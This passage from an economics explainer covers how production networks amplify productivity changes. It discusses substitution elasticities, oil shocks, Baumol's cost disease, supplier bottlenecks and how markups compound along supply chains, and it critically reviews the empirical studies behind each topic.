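change in log Y ≈ D_i · log A_i + ½ · (dD_i / d log A_i) · (log A_i)².

The first term is Hulten's. The second measures how the industry's Domar weight responds to the industry's productivity. This second term is negligible when productivity changes by 1%, but it can matter when productivity doubles, because the squared logarithm is then about 0.48.

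An equivalent method uses the average of the Domar weights before and after the change. In the example, the first industry's weight falls from 50% to 41.4% when its productivity doubles, so the average is 45.7%. Multiplying this by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.317, or a 37% rise in output. The approximation is good for a doubling but cannot reproduce the ceiling, because it uses only the slope of the weight at the starting point.

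With two inputs and workers who can move, the slope is

dD_i / d log A_i = −(1 − σ) · D_i · (1 − D_i).

If workers can't move, the slope is 1/σ times as steep, so immobility doubles the second-order effect at σ = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at σ = 0.1. Workers need time to change jobs, which is one reason to expect a sudden shortage to do more harm than a gradual one.

In a network, every buyer's ability to replace inputs can matter. Baqaee and Farhi show that if labour moves freely and is the only input that nobody produces,

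dD_i / d log A_i = −Σ_k (1 − σ_k) · D_k · V_ki.

The sum covers all buyers k, including households, whose weight is 1. V_ki measures how unevenly k's inputs depend on industry i, directly and through suppliers. It is the variance of that dependence across k's inputs, weighted by k's spending on each.

In a power shortage, households' willingness to switch between goods matters only if some goods depend more on electricity than others. If all final goods depended on it equally, buying different goods would not reduce households' dependence on electricity, and the effect of the shortage would depend on whether producers could replace electricity with labour or other inputs. Electricity production and Walmart both have Domar weights of about 4%, but shoppers can go to another shop. In Baqaee and Farhi's simulation of the US economy, a large fall in productivity in oil and gas reduced output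 much more than an equal fall in retail, although the two industries had similar sales.

The details of the network don't matter in the special case where all buyers have the same σ, labour is the only unproduced input, and improvements save only labour. In that case, Domar weights and σ are again enough to calculate the effect.

### The oil shocks of the 1970s

The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974 and peaked at $37 in 1980, after OPEC restricted supply and after revolution and war disrupted production in Iran. If σ were 1, spending on oil would have stayed the same share of GDP. Instead, its share rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979.

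Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% short of its trend between 1973 and 1980. Oil's 1972 Domar weight of 1.8% implies a loss of world output of 1.8% × 13% = 0.23%. The average of the two weights, 4.7%, implies a loss of 0.61%, or 2.6 times as much. The 13% is a rough figure, but the factor of 2.6 doesn't depend on it.

The factor is correct only if the shortfall caused the whole rise in oil's weight. If growing demand or fear of further shortages also pushed up the price, the effect of the lost production was probably between the two estimates. The averaging method also works only after the event. Forecasting the effect of a shortage requires an estimate of σ to predict how spending will change.

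### How amplification fades

Complementarity also weakens the multiplier from intermediate goods. In the economy that grows only corn, suppose that seed and labour each account for half of costs. At σ = 1 the multiplier stays at 2, so each doubling of productivity multiplies output by 2² = 4.

At σ = 0.5, the price of corn relative to wages, p, satisfies √p = (½ + ½√p)/√A, where A is productivity. Output per worker is 1/p, which equals (2√A − 1)². Seed's share of costs is ½/√A.

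| Productivity | Seed's share of costs | Multiplier | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.55 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 25% | 1.33 | 9.0 | 16 |
| 8 | 18% | 1.21 | 21.7 | 64 |

The first doubling of productivity multiplies output by 3.3, the second by 2.7 and the third by 2.4. Corn gets cheaper relative to wages, but farmers can't replace much labour with seed, so wages soon make up most of their costs. The multiplier approaches 1, and each doubling eventually does little more than double output. Output has no ceiling here, unlike in the two-input example, because the improvement saves labour as well as seed.

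Losses grow in the same way. If productivity halves, output falls to 0.17 of its original level, compared with 0.25 at σ = 1. If productivity falls to a quarter of its original level, the economy needs its entire harvest for seed and has nothing left to eat.

The growth formula g = γ̃ × 𝓛̄ still holds at every moment, but chain length is no longer constant, so one cannot assume that today's value will hold decades ahead. If intermediate goods and labour are complements, steady improvement shortens measured chains. Growth then slows even if every producer keeps improving at the same rate.

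### How easily producers replace inputs

Most estimates of σ between broad categories of input are below 1. In their simulation of the US economy, Baqaee and Farhi set σ at 0.5 between intermediate goods and labour, based largely on work by Enghin Atalay, whose estimates range from 0.4 to 0.8. They use 0.001 between different intermediate goods, so firms combine them in nearly fixed proportions, and 0.9 between final goods. Inputs from firms in the same industry are usually substitutes. For example, a carmaker can switch from one steel mill to another much more easily than from steel to rubber.

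These estimates mostly describe how producers respond within a few years. Over decades they can redesign products and replace machinery, so σ is probably higher. The history of US chain length allows a rough check. Suppose goods get 2% cheaper relative to wages each year and intermediate goods now make up 42% of costs. In a one-good economy, chain length would have fallen by about 21% over the past 50 years if σ were 0.5, and by about 10% if σ were 0.75. Fally measured a fall of a little over 10%. Part of that fall came from changes in what the economy produces, and outsourcing may have lengthened chains, so the comparison only suggests that amplification fades more slowly than short-run elasticities imply.

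Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance*, estimated a separate elasticity of substitution, σ, for each of 174 US industries. For each year, they looked for the σ at which the industry's 2012 budget shares and that year's prices reproduced a cost index based on the observed shares, and then averaged the results over the years. The mean across industries is 0.49, the median is 0.42, and 86% of industries are below 1.

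But 14% of the estimates are zero or negative. A negative σ means that an industry shifted its purchases towards inputs that had become more expensive. A cost-minimising producer would not do this with unchanged technology, so the technology probably changed. If a new design needs more copper and copper happens to become more expensive, the method will treat the additional copper as a response to its price. The estimates are also unreliable for years when relative prices had barely moved since 2012, because small unrelated changes in spending can then produce extreme values of σ.

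Nakano and Nishimura kept the negative values because they wanted their model to reproduce how prices and spending had moved together. They also argued that they did not need to correct for the effect of demand on prices, since competitive firms take prices as given. That is true of a single firm, but an entire industry can raise the price of an input such as copper by buying more of it.

### The cost of fluctuations

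When inputs are complements, a fall in one industry's productivity reduces the logarithm of output by more than an equally large rise increases it. Suppose productivity in one of two industries is as likely to halve as to double. At σ = 0.5, log output falls by 0.38 or rises by 0.32, so its average is lower than if productivity had stayed constant. At σ = 1, the two changes cancel.

Baqaee and Farhi calculated this loss for 88 US industries. If workers can't move between industries, year-to-year fluctuations in productivity lower average output by about 0.2%, and the larger fluctuations that build up over four years lower it by 1.3%. Free movement of workers roughly halves both losses. In the same simulations, people's dislike of uncertain incomes, the usual reason for considering fluctuations harmful, adds a loss of only 0.01% to 0.05%.

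Nakano and Nishimura estimate a far greater loss, equivalent to permanently giving up 7.1% of consumption. They drew 10,000 sets of random productivity shocks for their 174 industries and found that aggregate productivity fell by 2.32% on average, although the shocks averaged zero. Because each year's fall partly persists into the next, productivity settles 4.8% lower. People then invest less, which leaves the capital stock 7.1% smaller. These losses, measured against an otherwise identical economy with σ = 1 everywhere, lower the level of output but do not reduce growth year after year.

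The 2.32% is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. For an economy with one good whose intermediate goods make up a share a of costs, they derive an average loss from small shocks of

½ · a/(1 − a)² · (1 − σ) · τ²,

where τ is the standard deviation of the shocks. With a = 0.42 and their average values of σ = 0.49 and τ = 2.5%, the loss is 0.02%. Some industries are much more volatile than the average, but allowing for this only raises the result to about 0.04%. Volatile industries that also have very low or negative elasticities could add more, so a few extreme estimates may account for much of the total.

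The size of the shocks matters even more than σ because it enters the formula squared. In the simulations, aggregate productivity shocks have a standard deviation of 1.1%, twice the 0.54% that Nakano and Nishimura measured in US data. If they overestimated every industry's volatility by a factor of two, the true loss would be about a quarter as large. Errors in annual industry statistics look like productivity shocks, so they would bias the volatility estimates upward. The 7% loss is therefore better read as a sign that complementarity can cause substantial losses than as a measurement of their size.

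Longer chains increase the loss in the model. Cutting the share of labour and capital in every industry's costs by 10%, and replacing it with intermediate goods, raised the loss from 7.10% to 7.42% of consumption. Increasing that share by 10% reduced the loss to 6.84%. At σ = 1, the length of chains made almost no difference to average welfare.

This loss is small beside the possible gain in growth, so complementarity is a weak argument against long chains as such. In an economy with one good, where intermediate goods make up 42% of costs, the same 10% cut would lengthen the chain from 1.72 to 1.92. If producers continued to improve by 1% a year, annual growth would be 0.19 percentage points faster, which would make up for the additional 0.32% loss within two years.

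### Suppliers that improve at different speeds

An industry's improvement may depend on improvement by its suppliers. Better software and sensors do little for an electric car until someone makes a better battery. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, propose that new products often require several inputs to improve together, so an industry innovates less when some of its suppliers fall behind. Production in their model is Cobb-Douglas, but inputs are complements in invention. Uneven progress among suppliers therefore lowers the industry's productivity growth, which the price equation takes as given.

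They tested the idea on 462 US manufacturing industries in five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. They related each industry's productivity growth to the average and variance of its suppliers' productivity growth, weighting suppliers by how much the industry bought from them. For a given average, industries whose suppliers' growth was more uneven improved more slowly. The coefficient on the variance was −0.74 (standard error 0.12), and a doubling of the variance was associated with productivity growth about 0.9 percentage points slower.

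Improvement also became more uneven. The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries tripled from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to about 0.006, largely because computers and electronics improved so quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that manufacturing productivity grew by 3.3% on average between 1997 and 2007 (most likely per five years, the period used in their regressions). They calculate that it would have grown by 6.5%, not far below the rate of the earlier decades, if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level. In another calculation, slowing the ten fastest-improving industries and speeding up the slower half just enough to keep the average unchanged raised manufacturing productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points.

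A shock that hits suppliers and buyers at the same time could produce a similar pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predicted the unevenness among American suppliers from productivity growth in the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The coefficient hardly changed (−0.90, against −0.88 without this step), but the foreign figures were only weak predictors. They also found that the future variance of suppliers' growth did not predict slower growth today. In patent data, technical fields produced fewer new patents when patenting had grown unevenly across the fields they cited. The main result held when they excluded computers and electronics, though the standard error was much larger.

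Speeding up one supplier's improvement raises the average improvement across a buyer's suppliers, which helps the buyer, but can also raise the variance, which hurts. With the main coefficients, the harm outweighs the benefit once a supplier improves about 54 percentage points more over five years than the buyer's average supplier. This contradicts the model, in which an improvement in any input always helps. The equation is therefore least reliable for extreme cases such as computers, which contributed much of the rise in variance and hence much of the estimated slowdown.

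If the explanation is right, productivity should grow rapidly once the lagging industries catch up. Acemoglu and colleagues call this prediction "strong—perhaps even rash" in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*.

The most serious objection, raised by Fernald and Piga (2023) in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, is that the manufacturing dataset looks very different from others. They argue that the study therefore cannot explain the main turning points in US productivity growth, which slowed after the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. Correcting anomalies in the dataset's cost shares, if anything, strengthened the original result. But when Fernald and Piga repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, uneven improvement among suppliers appeared, if anything, to help growth.

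Broad industry categories can hide a bottleneck, because they average a lagging battery maker with all other makers of electrical equipment. The reversal therefore does not refute the idea. But the sign of the effect depends on the dataset, so the claim that uneven improvement caused the US slowdown remains a hypothesis.

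## Slow-improving services, as final goods and as inputs

When goods are complements, spending shifts from industries that improve quickly to those that improve slowly. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) argued that this shift could gradually halt growth. Economists call the rising relative cost of slow-improving services "Baumol's cost disease."

### The cost disease

Baumol divided the economy into two sectors according to whether labor is a means of making the product or is the product itself. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so its maker can keep reducing them. In teaching and live music, people pay for the work itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of the musicians' combined time, and audiences would object to a faster performance. Baumol saw the difference between the sectors as one of degree,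 since technology can save time in services too. For example, jet aircraft shorten a visiting lecturer's trip, and broadcasting offers a close substitute for concerts.

Suppose that output per hour grows by 3% a year in manufacturing and not at all in services, and that both sectors use only labour. The sectors compete for the same workers, so wages rise by 3% a year in both. An hour of factory work costs 3% more each year but produces 3% more, so the cost of a manufactured good stays the same. The cost of a service rises by 3% a year without limit.

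The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. If they spend fixed shares of their budgets on goods and services, they buy fewer services relative to goods, and growth continues at the same rate. Baumol thought that theatres, fine restaurants and handmade furniture would lose customers in this way. But if people keep buying goods and services in the same proportions, workers have to move into services. The economy's growth rate is then

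g = γ / (1 + K·e^(γt)),

where γ is productivity growth in manufacturing, K is the initial number of service workers per manufacturing worker, and t is the number of years. This equals manufacturing's productivity growth times its share of the workforce. If the two sectors start with equal shares, growth is 1.5%. After 28 years, services employ 70% of workers and growth has fallen to 0.9%. After a century it is 0.14%.

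The shift is slower if buyers can partly replace services with goods. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, services take 56 years to reach 70%. Rising incomes can speed up the shift if richer people want proportionally more services. In either case, people keep getting richer, because an hour's pay buys as many services as before and more goods.

US prices have moved roughly as Baumol predicted. According to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023), the prices of health care, education and childcare rose much faster than the consumer price index between 1990 and 2020, while clothing, food and televisions became relatively cheaper.

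*How production networks amplify economic growth* points out that services can become relatively expensive even if they improve as fast as manufacturing, because manufacturers have longer production chains and so benefit from more improvements made earlier in the chain.

### When the slow industry sells to other producers

Baumol's conclusion depends on the assumption that households buy the slow-improving service. Oulton showed that the conclusion can reverse when other producers buy the service (*Must the growth rate decline?*, Bank of England paper, 1999; journal article, 2001).

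Oulton compares haircuts with business services. In an economy that produces only cars and haircuts, improvements in car making no longer raise the output of a worker who moves from a car plant to a hairdresser. If service firms instead sell only to carmakers, a worker who moves to one still helps to make cars. Improvements in the car plant then raise the number of cars made with the same services, and any improvement in the service firm adds to that gain.

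The same thing happens in the two-industry economy from earlier sections. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in finished goods and 0.5% in materials, and the finished-goods industry raises materials' share of its costs from 50% to 60% and lowers labour's share.

| | Materials are 50% of costs | Materials are 60% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in materials | 44% | 55% |
| Domar weight of finished goods | 1.11 | 1.14 |
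| Domar weight of materials | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Average productivity growth | 2.17% | 2.06% |
| Chain length | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| GDP growth | 3.61% | 3.75% |

Average productivity growth falls because the slow-improving industry now accounts for more of gross output, but the production chain lengthens by more than enough to offset this.

The finished-goods industry's 3% productivity growth on gross output is equivalent to 3%/0.5 = 6% on value added before the change and 3%/0.4 = 7.5% after it, because value added falls from 50% to 40% of the industry's output. Holding the value-added rates fixed at 6% in finished goods and 0.625% in materials would wrongly suggest that overall growth falls to 3.07% as workers move into materials. Oulton argues that the gross-output rates should be held constant instead, because they describe how firms actually produce things.

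### The conditions for a reversal

In Oulton's model, where the supplier buys only labour, growth rises if the supplier's productivity is growing and its share of the buyer's costs increases. In a network, replacing labour with an input raises growth if the input gets cheaper relative to wages, which can happen even if its producer doesn't improve. In the example, the materials industry also buys finished goods, which get cheaper quickly, so the shift towards materials raises growth unless the industry's productivity falls by 0.6% a year or more.

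The condition that the service's cost share rises is harder to meet. When a service gets cheaper relative to wages, its share of the buyer's costs rises only if the elasticity of substitution between the service and labour is above one. Most estimates for broad categories of input are below one, so falling prices alone would probably reduce the share. If business services' share has risen anyway, firms must have had other reasons to buy more of them, such as new technology or outsourcing.

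Outsourcing is a further problem for Oulton's calculation, which holds each industry's productivity growth constant. If a factory dismisses its cleaners and hires the same people through a contractor, the service industry grows and the calculation counts a gain, even though production stays the same. Oulton replies that mere relabelling would not consistently move work from manufacturing to services for decades, and that specialist firms may organise the work better. This is a good reason to expect some real gain, but it does not show how large.

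The result also does not mean that governments should push workers into business services. Oulton assumes competitive markets, in which firms already buy as many services as are worth their cost. Forcing firms to buy more could raise the growth rate but would lower the level of output.

Baumol accepted Oulton's argument, saying in a 2001 interview, "He's absolutely right." But households also buy services directly, and Baumol's original argument still holds for those. *The Growth Disease at 50* (Hartwig and Krämer, 2017) cites a model by Sasaki (2007) in which both households and producers buy services. In that model, growth eventually declines whatever the elasticity of substitution between services and labour.

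### Evidence on business services

Oulton's figures for the United Kingdom support the reversal. Productivity in financial and business services grew by 0.68% a year between 1973 and 1995, compared with 0.90% in manufacturing. The Domar weight of financial and business services rose from 0.08 in 1979 to 0.20 in 1995, which added 0.08 percentage points to annual growth. Overall productivity growth was 0.94% a year with the 1995 weights and would have been 0.85% with the 1979 weights. The decline of mining, where measured productivity was falling, added another 0.08 points, but the shrinking weight of the other goods industries cancelled this out.

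Hartwig and Krämer repeated the calculation with EU KLEMS, a newer database of industry productivity, and found that changing weights had instead lowered British productivity growth by 0.33 points over the same years. About half of the gap between their result and Oulton's comes from finance and business services, whose productivity fell in the newer data. Most of the rest comes from manufacturing, whose Domar weight fell by 0.03 in Oulton's data and by 0.37 in EU KLEMS.

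Part of the manufacturing gap probably arises because Oulton left out sales within the sector. His 1979 figure also looks doubtful, because it implies that British manufacturers' sales to other sectors were worth less than 2% of the economy's final output, compared with 9% in 1995. If the 1979 figure is too low, manufacturing lost more weight than he found, and the change in weights was less favourable.

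Hartwig and Krämer then examined all the G7 countries except Canada. They multiplied the change in each industry's Domar weight by its average productivity growth, which gives the effect of the changing weights on annual growth by the end of the period. The table shows their rounded results in percentage points.

| Country and period | Business services | All services | Goods industries | Total |
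|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1970–2007 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| United States, 1977–2007 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Japan, 1973–2006 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| Italy, 1970–2007 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| France, 1980–2007 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Germany, 1991–2007 | −0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 |

Business services gained weight in all six countries, but their measured productivity fell, so they did not meet Oulton's other condition. But in every country except Germany, the shrinking weight of goods industries reduced growth more than the expansion of services did. The cost disease may not explain all of this loss of growth, because importing more manufactured goods also reduces the weight of a country's own manufacturers.

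Oulton doubts that productivity in business services really fell, since that would suggest firms were forgetting how to do their work. Hartwig and Krämer reply that many of these firms are small and face little competition. That would explain a low level of productivity better than a decades-long decline. They also acknowledge that the data are poor. Around 2000, 48% of European statistical offices used unsuitable price indices to calculate the real output of business services.

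Correcting such errors would mainly change how much productivity growth statisticians attribute to each industry. If they underestimate the growth of a service that only producers buy, they also underestimate how much of it those producers use. The buyers' productivity then appears to grow faster than it does. The understatement for the service and the overstatement for its buyers cancel in the economy's total productivity growth, provided that statisticians adjust outputs and inputs separately for price changes.

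The errors still affect estimates of how much the shift towards services slows growth, so Hartwig and Krämer tried several corrections. When they replaced negative productivity growth in finance and business services with zero, the total effect became positive only in Germany. When they gave business services half the average productivity growth of the market sector, it also became positive in France. With the full average, it became positive in Japan too. The effect remained negative in Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States under every correction, so the finding for these three countries does not depend on falling productivity in business services.

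### The effect on US productivity since 1948

Baqaee and Farhi estimate the net effect over a longer period. They multiplied each US industry's productivity growth in every year from 1948 to 2014 by its Domar weight in that year and added up the results, which gave cumulative productivity growth of 68%. When they fixed every industry's weight at its 1948 value, as it would be if all elasticities were one and budget shares never changed, the total was 87%. The changing weights therefore reduced cumulative growth by 19 percentage points, which they round to 20 in their summary.

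The loss averages about 0.2 percentage points a year, or 0.3 if the totals are logarithmic. If the weights shifted steadily, the annual loss would have been about twice the average by the end of the period, which is consistent with Hartwig and Krämer's 0.46 points for the United States.

Domar weights include sales to producers, so the estimate includes any gain from the growth of intermediate services. That gain was evidently too small to offset the loss. The calculation does not show why the weights changed. Complementarity and rising incomes both contribute, as Baqaee and Farhi note, and imports and outsourcing may too. The calculation also assumes that each industry would have improved at the rate it did even if the weights had stayed constant.

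In *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2026) find that services account for a growing share of both intermediate goods and capital goods. Services have become more expensive relative to goods in consumption and intermediate use, but cheaper in investment. To match these prices, their model treats goods and services as complements in intermediate use and as substitutes in investment. Investment therefore shifts towards the inputs that are getting cheaper, the opposite of the cost disease.

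In a 2023 version of the paper, Gaggl and colleagues attributed 20–25% of US growth after 2000 to reallocation between industries. This is consistent with Baqaee and Farhi's result, which covers productivity growth but not growth from capital accumulation. Gaggl and colleagues also found in the 2023 version that productivity growth in producing intermediate goods had stagnated, which contributed to the recent slowdown.

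### Chain length over economic development

McNerney and colleagues suggest that production chains lengthen as a country industrialises and shorten as it turns to services. A factory that buys steel, chemicals and machine parts has a longer chain than a farm that uses mostly family labour. Later, households spend more on health care and education, which have short chains because their providers spend much of their budgets on wages. If chains do change in this way, growth should first speed up and then slow down, even if average productivity growth stays the same.

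This argument holds even if services improve as fast as other industries. Suppose that every industry improves by 1% a year and households move a tenth of their spending from transport equipment to health care. The chain length is about 3.6 for transport equipment and about 2.3 for health care, so the average chain shortens by 0.13 and growth falls by 0.13 percentage points. If health care also improves more slowly than transport equipment, the cost disease lowers growth further.

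*Structural change, growth, and volatility* (Moro, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the later stage of development. In its two-sector model, based on US manufacturing and services, a larger share of services in GDP reduces productivity growth, and the expansion of services as income rises accounts for a large part of the difference in growth in GDP per head between upper-middle-income and high-income economies. The model shows that the effect could be large, but not how much of the actual difference comes from services and how much from poorer countries adopting existing technology.

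Evidence on the later stage is mixed. US chains shortened over the half-century that Fally studied, partly because value added shifted towards industries closer to final buyers. But in Oulton's British data, the sum of the Domar weights rose from 1.29 in 1979 to 1.35 in 1995, so chains lengthened by 5% while services expanded. Chains shorten when households buy services instead of manufactured goods, but they lengthen when a manufacturer buys services to replace its own employees' work. If the manufacturer buys services instead of materials, its chain usually shortens, because services tend to have shorter chains of their own. The effect of a rising service share on chain length therefore depends on who buys the services and what the services replace.

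Rising wages may also help keep chains long in rich countries. McNerney and colleagues suggest that expensive labour encourages firms to invent methods that use less of it relative to purchased inputs. However, when labour and intermediate goods are complements, rising wages also increase labour's share of costs, which tends to shorten chains.

There is less evidence for the early stage. China's chains lengthened considerably between 1995 and 2009, but China was already a large manufacturer with long chains in 1995. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that their data include no undeveloped countries, so they could not check whether such economies have short chains. India, one of the poorer countries they studied, had much shorter chains than China but slightly longer ones than the United States.

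Tables for very poor countries would also need careful interpretation. When a family that used to grind its own grain starts buying flour from a mill, the measured chain lengthens, but growth does not necessarily speed up.

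## Markups, taxes and other distortions along the chain

The price equation assumes that producers sell at cost. Many charge more, governments tax their sales, lenders charge them for credit, and thieves take some of what they make. Economists use the term "distortion" for anything that separates a good's price from the cost of making it. Like improvements, distortions spread from one producer to the next.

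### How markups compound

Suppose a materials maker spends 100 on labour, adds a 20% markup and sells its output for 120. The buyer turns these materials into finished goods at no further cost and adds another 20%. Households pay 120 × 1.2 = 144, which is 44% above the labour cost rather than 40%, because the second markup also applies to the first.

If the second producer also hired workers, only part of its costs would carry two markups. When every producer spends fixed shares of its budget on each input and charges the same markup, a good's price relative to wages rises by a factor of

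μ^𝓛,

where μ is the ratio of price to cost and 𝓛 the good's output multiplier. In the two-industry economy, 20% markups make finished goods 36% more expensive and materials 28% more expensive.

Ownership can therefore affect prices. The cheesemaker's sale of the cellar left the price of cheese unchanged only because neither owner charged a markup. If each had charged a 20% markup, the sale would have raised the price from 20% to 44% above cost.

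Sales taxes compound in the same way. A value-added tax avoids this by letting firms reclaim the tax on their inputs.

Markups can raise prices without lowering output. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, give the example of a production line in which each producer has only one input and one customer. Markups there cannot move workers or materials elsewhere, so output stays the same and income shifts from wages to profits.

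Markups reduce output when producers can substitute one input for another. In the economy that grows only corn, suppose that seed makes up half of costs and σ is 1. Chain length is then 2, so a 20% markup raises the price of corn by 44% relative to wages, and an hour's pay buys 31% less corn. Farmers also sow too little of the overpriced seed, but this lowers GDP by only 2.8%. Most of what workers lose goes to farm owners.

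These figures hold hours of work constant. *Distortions in Production Networks* (Bigio and La'O, 2020) shows that small distortions in an otherwise efficient economy have almost no effect on productivity but open a gap between what people earn and what their work produces. If lower pay leads people to work less, GDP falls further.

### When a seller keeps part of the saving

Suppose the materials industry improves by 3% but also raises its markup from zero to 1%. Relative to wages, the price of materials then falls by 2.22% instead of 3.33%, and the price of finished goods falls by 1.11% instead of 1.67%. GDP still grows by about 1.67%. Workers can buy 1.11% more, and the other 0.56% of GDP goes to the owners of the materials industry.

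Prices no longer reflect the whole improvement. McNerney and colleagues infer productivity from prices, so they would estimate the materials industry's improvement at 2% instead of 3%.

A rise in markups reduces output more when markups are already high. Baqaee and Farhi show that a higher markup affects output like a fall in productivity combined with a release of resources, because the markup doesn't destroy anything. These two effects cancel only in an efficient economy. In the corn economy with 20% markups, raising the ratio of price to cost by another 1% reduces GDP by 0.29%. If farmers there become 1% more productive and keep half of the saving as a higher markup, GDP rises by 1.86% instead of 2%.

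A constant markup makes corn more expensive without slowing the yearly fall in its price. It lowers income but not income growth, unless the markup also affects how fast producers improve.

### How much of the income gap between countries distortions explain

At the end of the twentieth century, income per head in the United States was more than 50 times that in Ethiopia or Tanzania. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, argues that intermediate goods help explain such gaps because the same distortion reduces output at each stage of production. If thieves take half of every producer's output, they take half of the steel, half of the cars made from the remaining steel, and half of the pizzas delivered in the remaining cars.

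Jones's multiplier is the balanced-growth multiplier from the section on capital goods, applied to income levels. When intermediate goods make up half of gross output and capital earns a third of GDP, the multiplier is 3, compared with 1.5 without intermediate goods. Doubling every producer's productivity therefore raises long-run income eightfold instead of 2.8-fold.

The size of the loss also depends on what happens to the goods that producers lose. The table applies Jones's formulas to an economy in which every producer loses 20% of its output.

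| What happens to the lost output | Long-run income without intermediate goods | Long-run income with intermediate goods |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the economy | −28% | −49% |
| Households receive its value | −11% | −23% |

The second row describes a tax whose revenue the government returns to households, or a markup whose profits go to households. The distortion lowers income even though it is the same in every industry. It applies once to a good that households consume, but when producers use a good, it applies again each time someone makes something from it.

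These are effects on the level of income. Removing the distortion in the bottom right-hand cell would eventually raise income by about 30%. If that took 20 years, growth would be about 1.3 percentage points faster during those years and would then return to its old rate.

To estimate how much of the income gap between countries the mechanism could explain, Jones compared a rich country based on the United States with a poor one based on China and India. He took the spread of productivity and distortions across producers from studies of manufacturing plants. In the main calculation, the rich country was 4.7 times as rich as the poor one without intermediate goods and 29 times as rich with them. The actual ratios in 2000 were 8.9 for China and 14.6 for India, so the calculation with intermediate goods overstates the gap.

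Much of that result comes from productivity differences that the model takes as given. Average productivity in the poor country was 60% of the rich country's, a figure Jones obtained by assuming that firms near the top of the distribution were equally productive in both. When the countries had identical productivity, adding intermediate goods raised the income ratio only from 3.4 to 4.3. Schooling accounts for a factor of 1.52 in each ratio, so distortions account for a factor of 2.8 with intermediate goods and 2.2 without them. These estimates also depend on an assumed average distortion of 20% in the poor country, which the plant data do not measure.

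Weak links also mattered less than Jones expected. Making intermediate goods almost impossible to replace raised the amplification in the main calculation only from 5.5 to 6.8, because a competitive economy moves extra workers and machines into its least productive industries. Weak links may still explain why single reforms often disappoint, since repairing the power supply does little for a factory that also lacks spare parts and transport.

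Hang, Krishna and Tang show in *Input-Output Networks and Misallocation* that calculations with and without intermediate goods give the same productivity loss if nothing distorts purchases of those goods. The extra loss from including intermediate goods therefore depends on where the distortions are, as well as on how much producers buy from one another.

The multiplier seems to differ little between rich and poor countries. Intermediate goods averaged 53% of gross output across 35 countries around 2000, and this share had no apparent relationship to income. The multiplier enlarges the effect of other disadvantages, but these data, which include few very poor countries, provide no evidence that countries are poor because their production chains are short.

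### Why sales give the wrong weights

In the chain with two 20% markups, final sales are 144 and the materials maker sells 120, so its Domar weight is 120/144 = 0.83. Yet a 1% improvement in materials yields 1% more finished goods. The Domar weight understates this effect because the second producer's markup inflates GDP without changing how much the finished goods depend on materials.

Baqaee and Farhi therefore replace Domar weights with cost-based weights, which divide each purchase by the buyer's costs instead of its revenue. The input coefficients used here are already shares of spending, so the new weights are

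**D̃** = (I − A)⁻¹**θ**,

where **θ** lists each good's share of final sales. Materials are the second producer's only cost, so their cost-based weight is 1. Without markups, these weights equal the Domar weights.

Sales can also understate the multiplier for the whole economy. If the United States made a single good and sold it at a 10% markup, its gross output of 1.72 times GDP would imply a multiplier of about 1.86. Correcting the weights for a real economy requires estimates of every producer's markup, because input-output tables record revenue but usually not total economic costs.

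Even the correct weights leave out the effect of moving resources between firms, which matters in an inefficient economy. Suppose an hour of labor costs 20 at each of two firms, and one sells what that hour produces for 20 and the other for 30. Moving an hour to the second firm raises the value of output by 10, although neither firm has become more productive. The firm with the higher markup was too small because its high price had discouraged buyers.

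If labour is the only unproduced input and total hours are constant, growth is

g = Σ_i D̃_i γ_i − [Σ_i D̃_i × (growth of μ_i) + (growth of labour's share of income)].

The first sum measures technology, and the rest, including the minus sign, measures changes in allocation. When markups are constant and labour's share of income falls, workers must have moved towards producers whose goods carry higher markups, which raises output. When markups rise, part of the fall in labour's share is a transfer to owners, and the first term in the brackets removes that part.

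### Markups and US productivity

Baqaee and Farhi applied this method, with capital included, to US data from 1997 to 2015. They attribute about half of productivity growth to better allocation. Average markups rose mainly because high-markup firms, which had been too small, gained market share.

A second calculation estimates how much productivity would rise if all markups disappeared while technology stayed the same. The table compares three ways of estimating markups.

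| Source of markup estimates | Average markup | Gain in 1997 | Gain in 2015 | 2015 gain without input-output links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' costs, including the cost of capital | 5% | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| Accounting profits | 10% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Estimated production functions | 16% | 23% | 25% | 14% |

Input-output links make the efficiency loss from markups roughly twice as large or more. This loss grew between 1997 and 2015, even though reallocation was raising productivity. Markups became more unequal, so productivity under the best possible allocation rose faster than actual productivity.

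Both results depend heavily on differences between firms in the same industry. When Baqaee and Farhi replaced firms with industry averages, the contribution of reallocation to growth became negligible, and the 2015 gain from removing markups fell to between 0.7% and 4%. But there are no data on which US firms buy from which, so they assumed that firms in an industry use the same inputs. They also assumed that publicly listed companies represent the rest. Lowering the elasticity of substitution between firms in the same industry from 8 to 4 reduced the 13% gain to 8%.

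The possible gain of 11–25% is a one-off rise in the level of productivity. Achieving it could slow growth, because the prospect of high profits encourages firms to enter markets and innovate. The calculation leaves out this effect.

### The case for subsidising upstream industries

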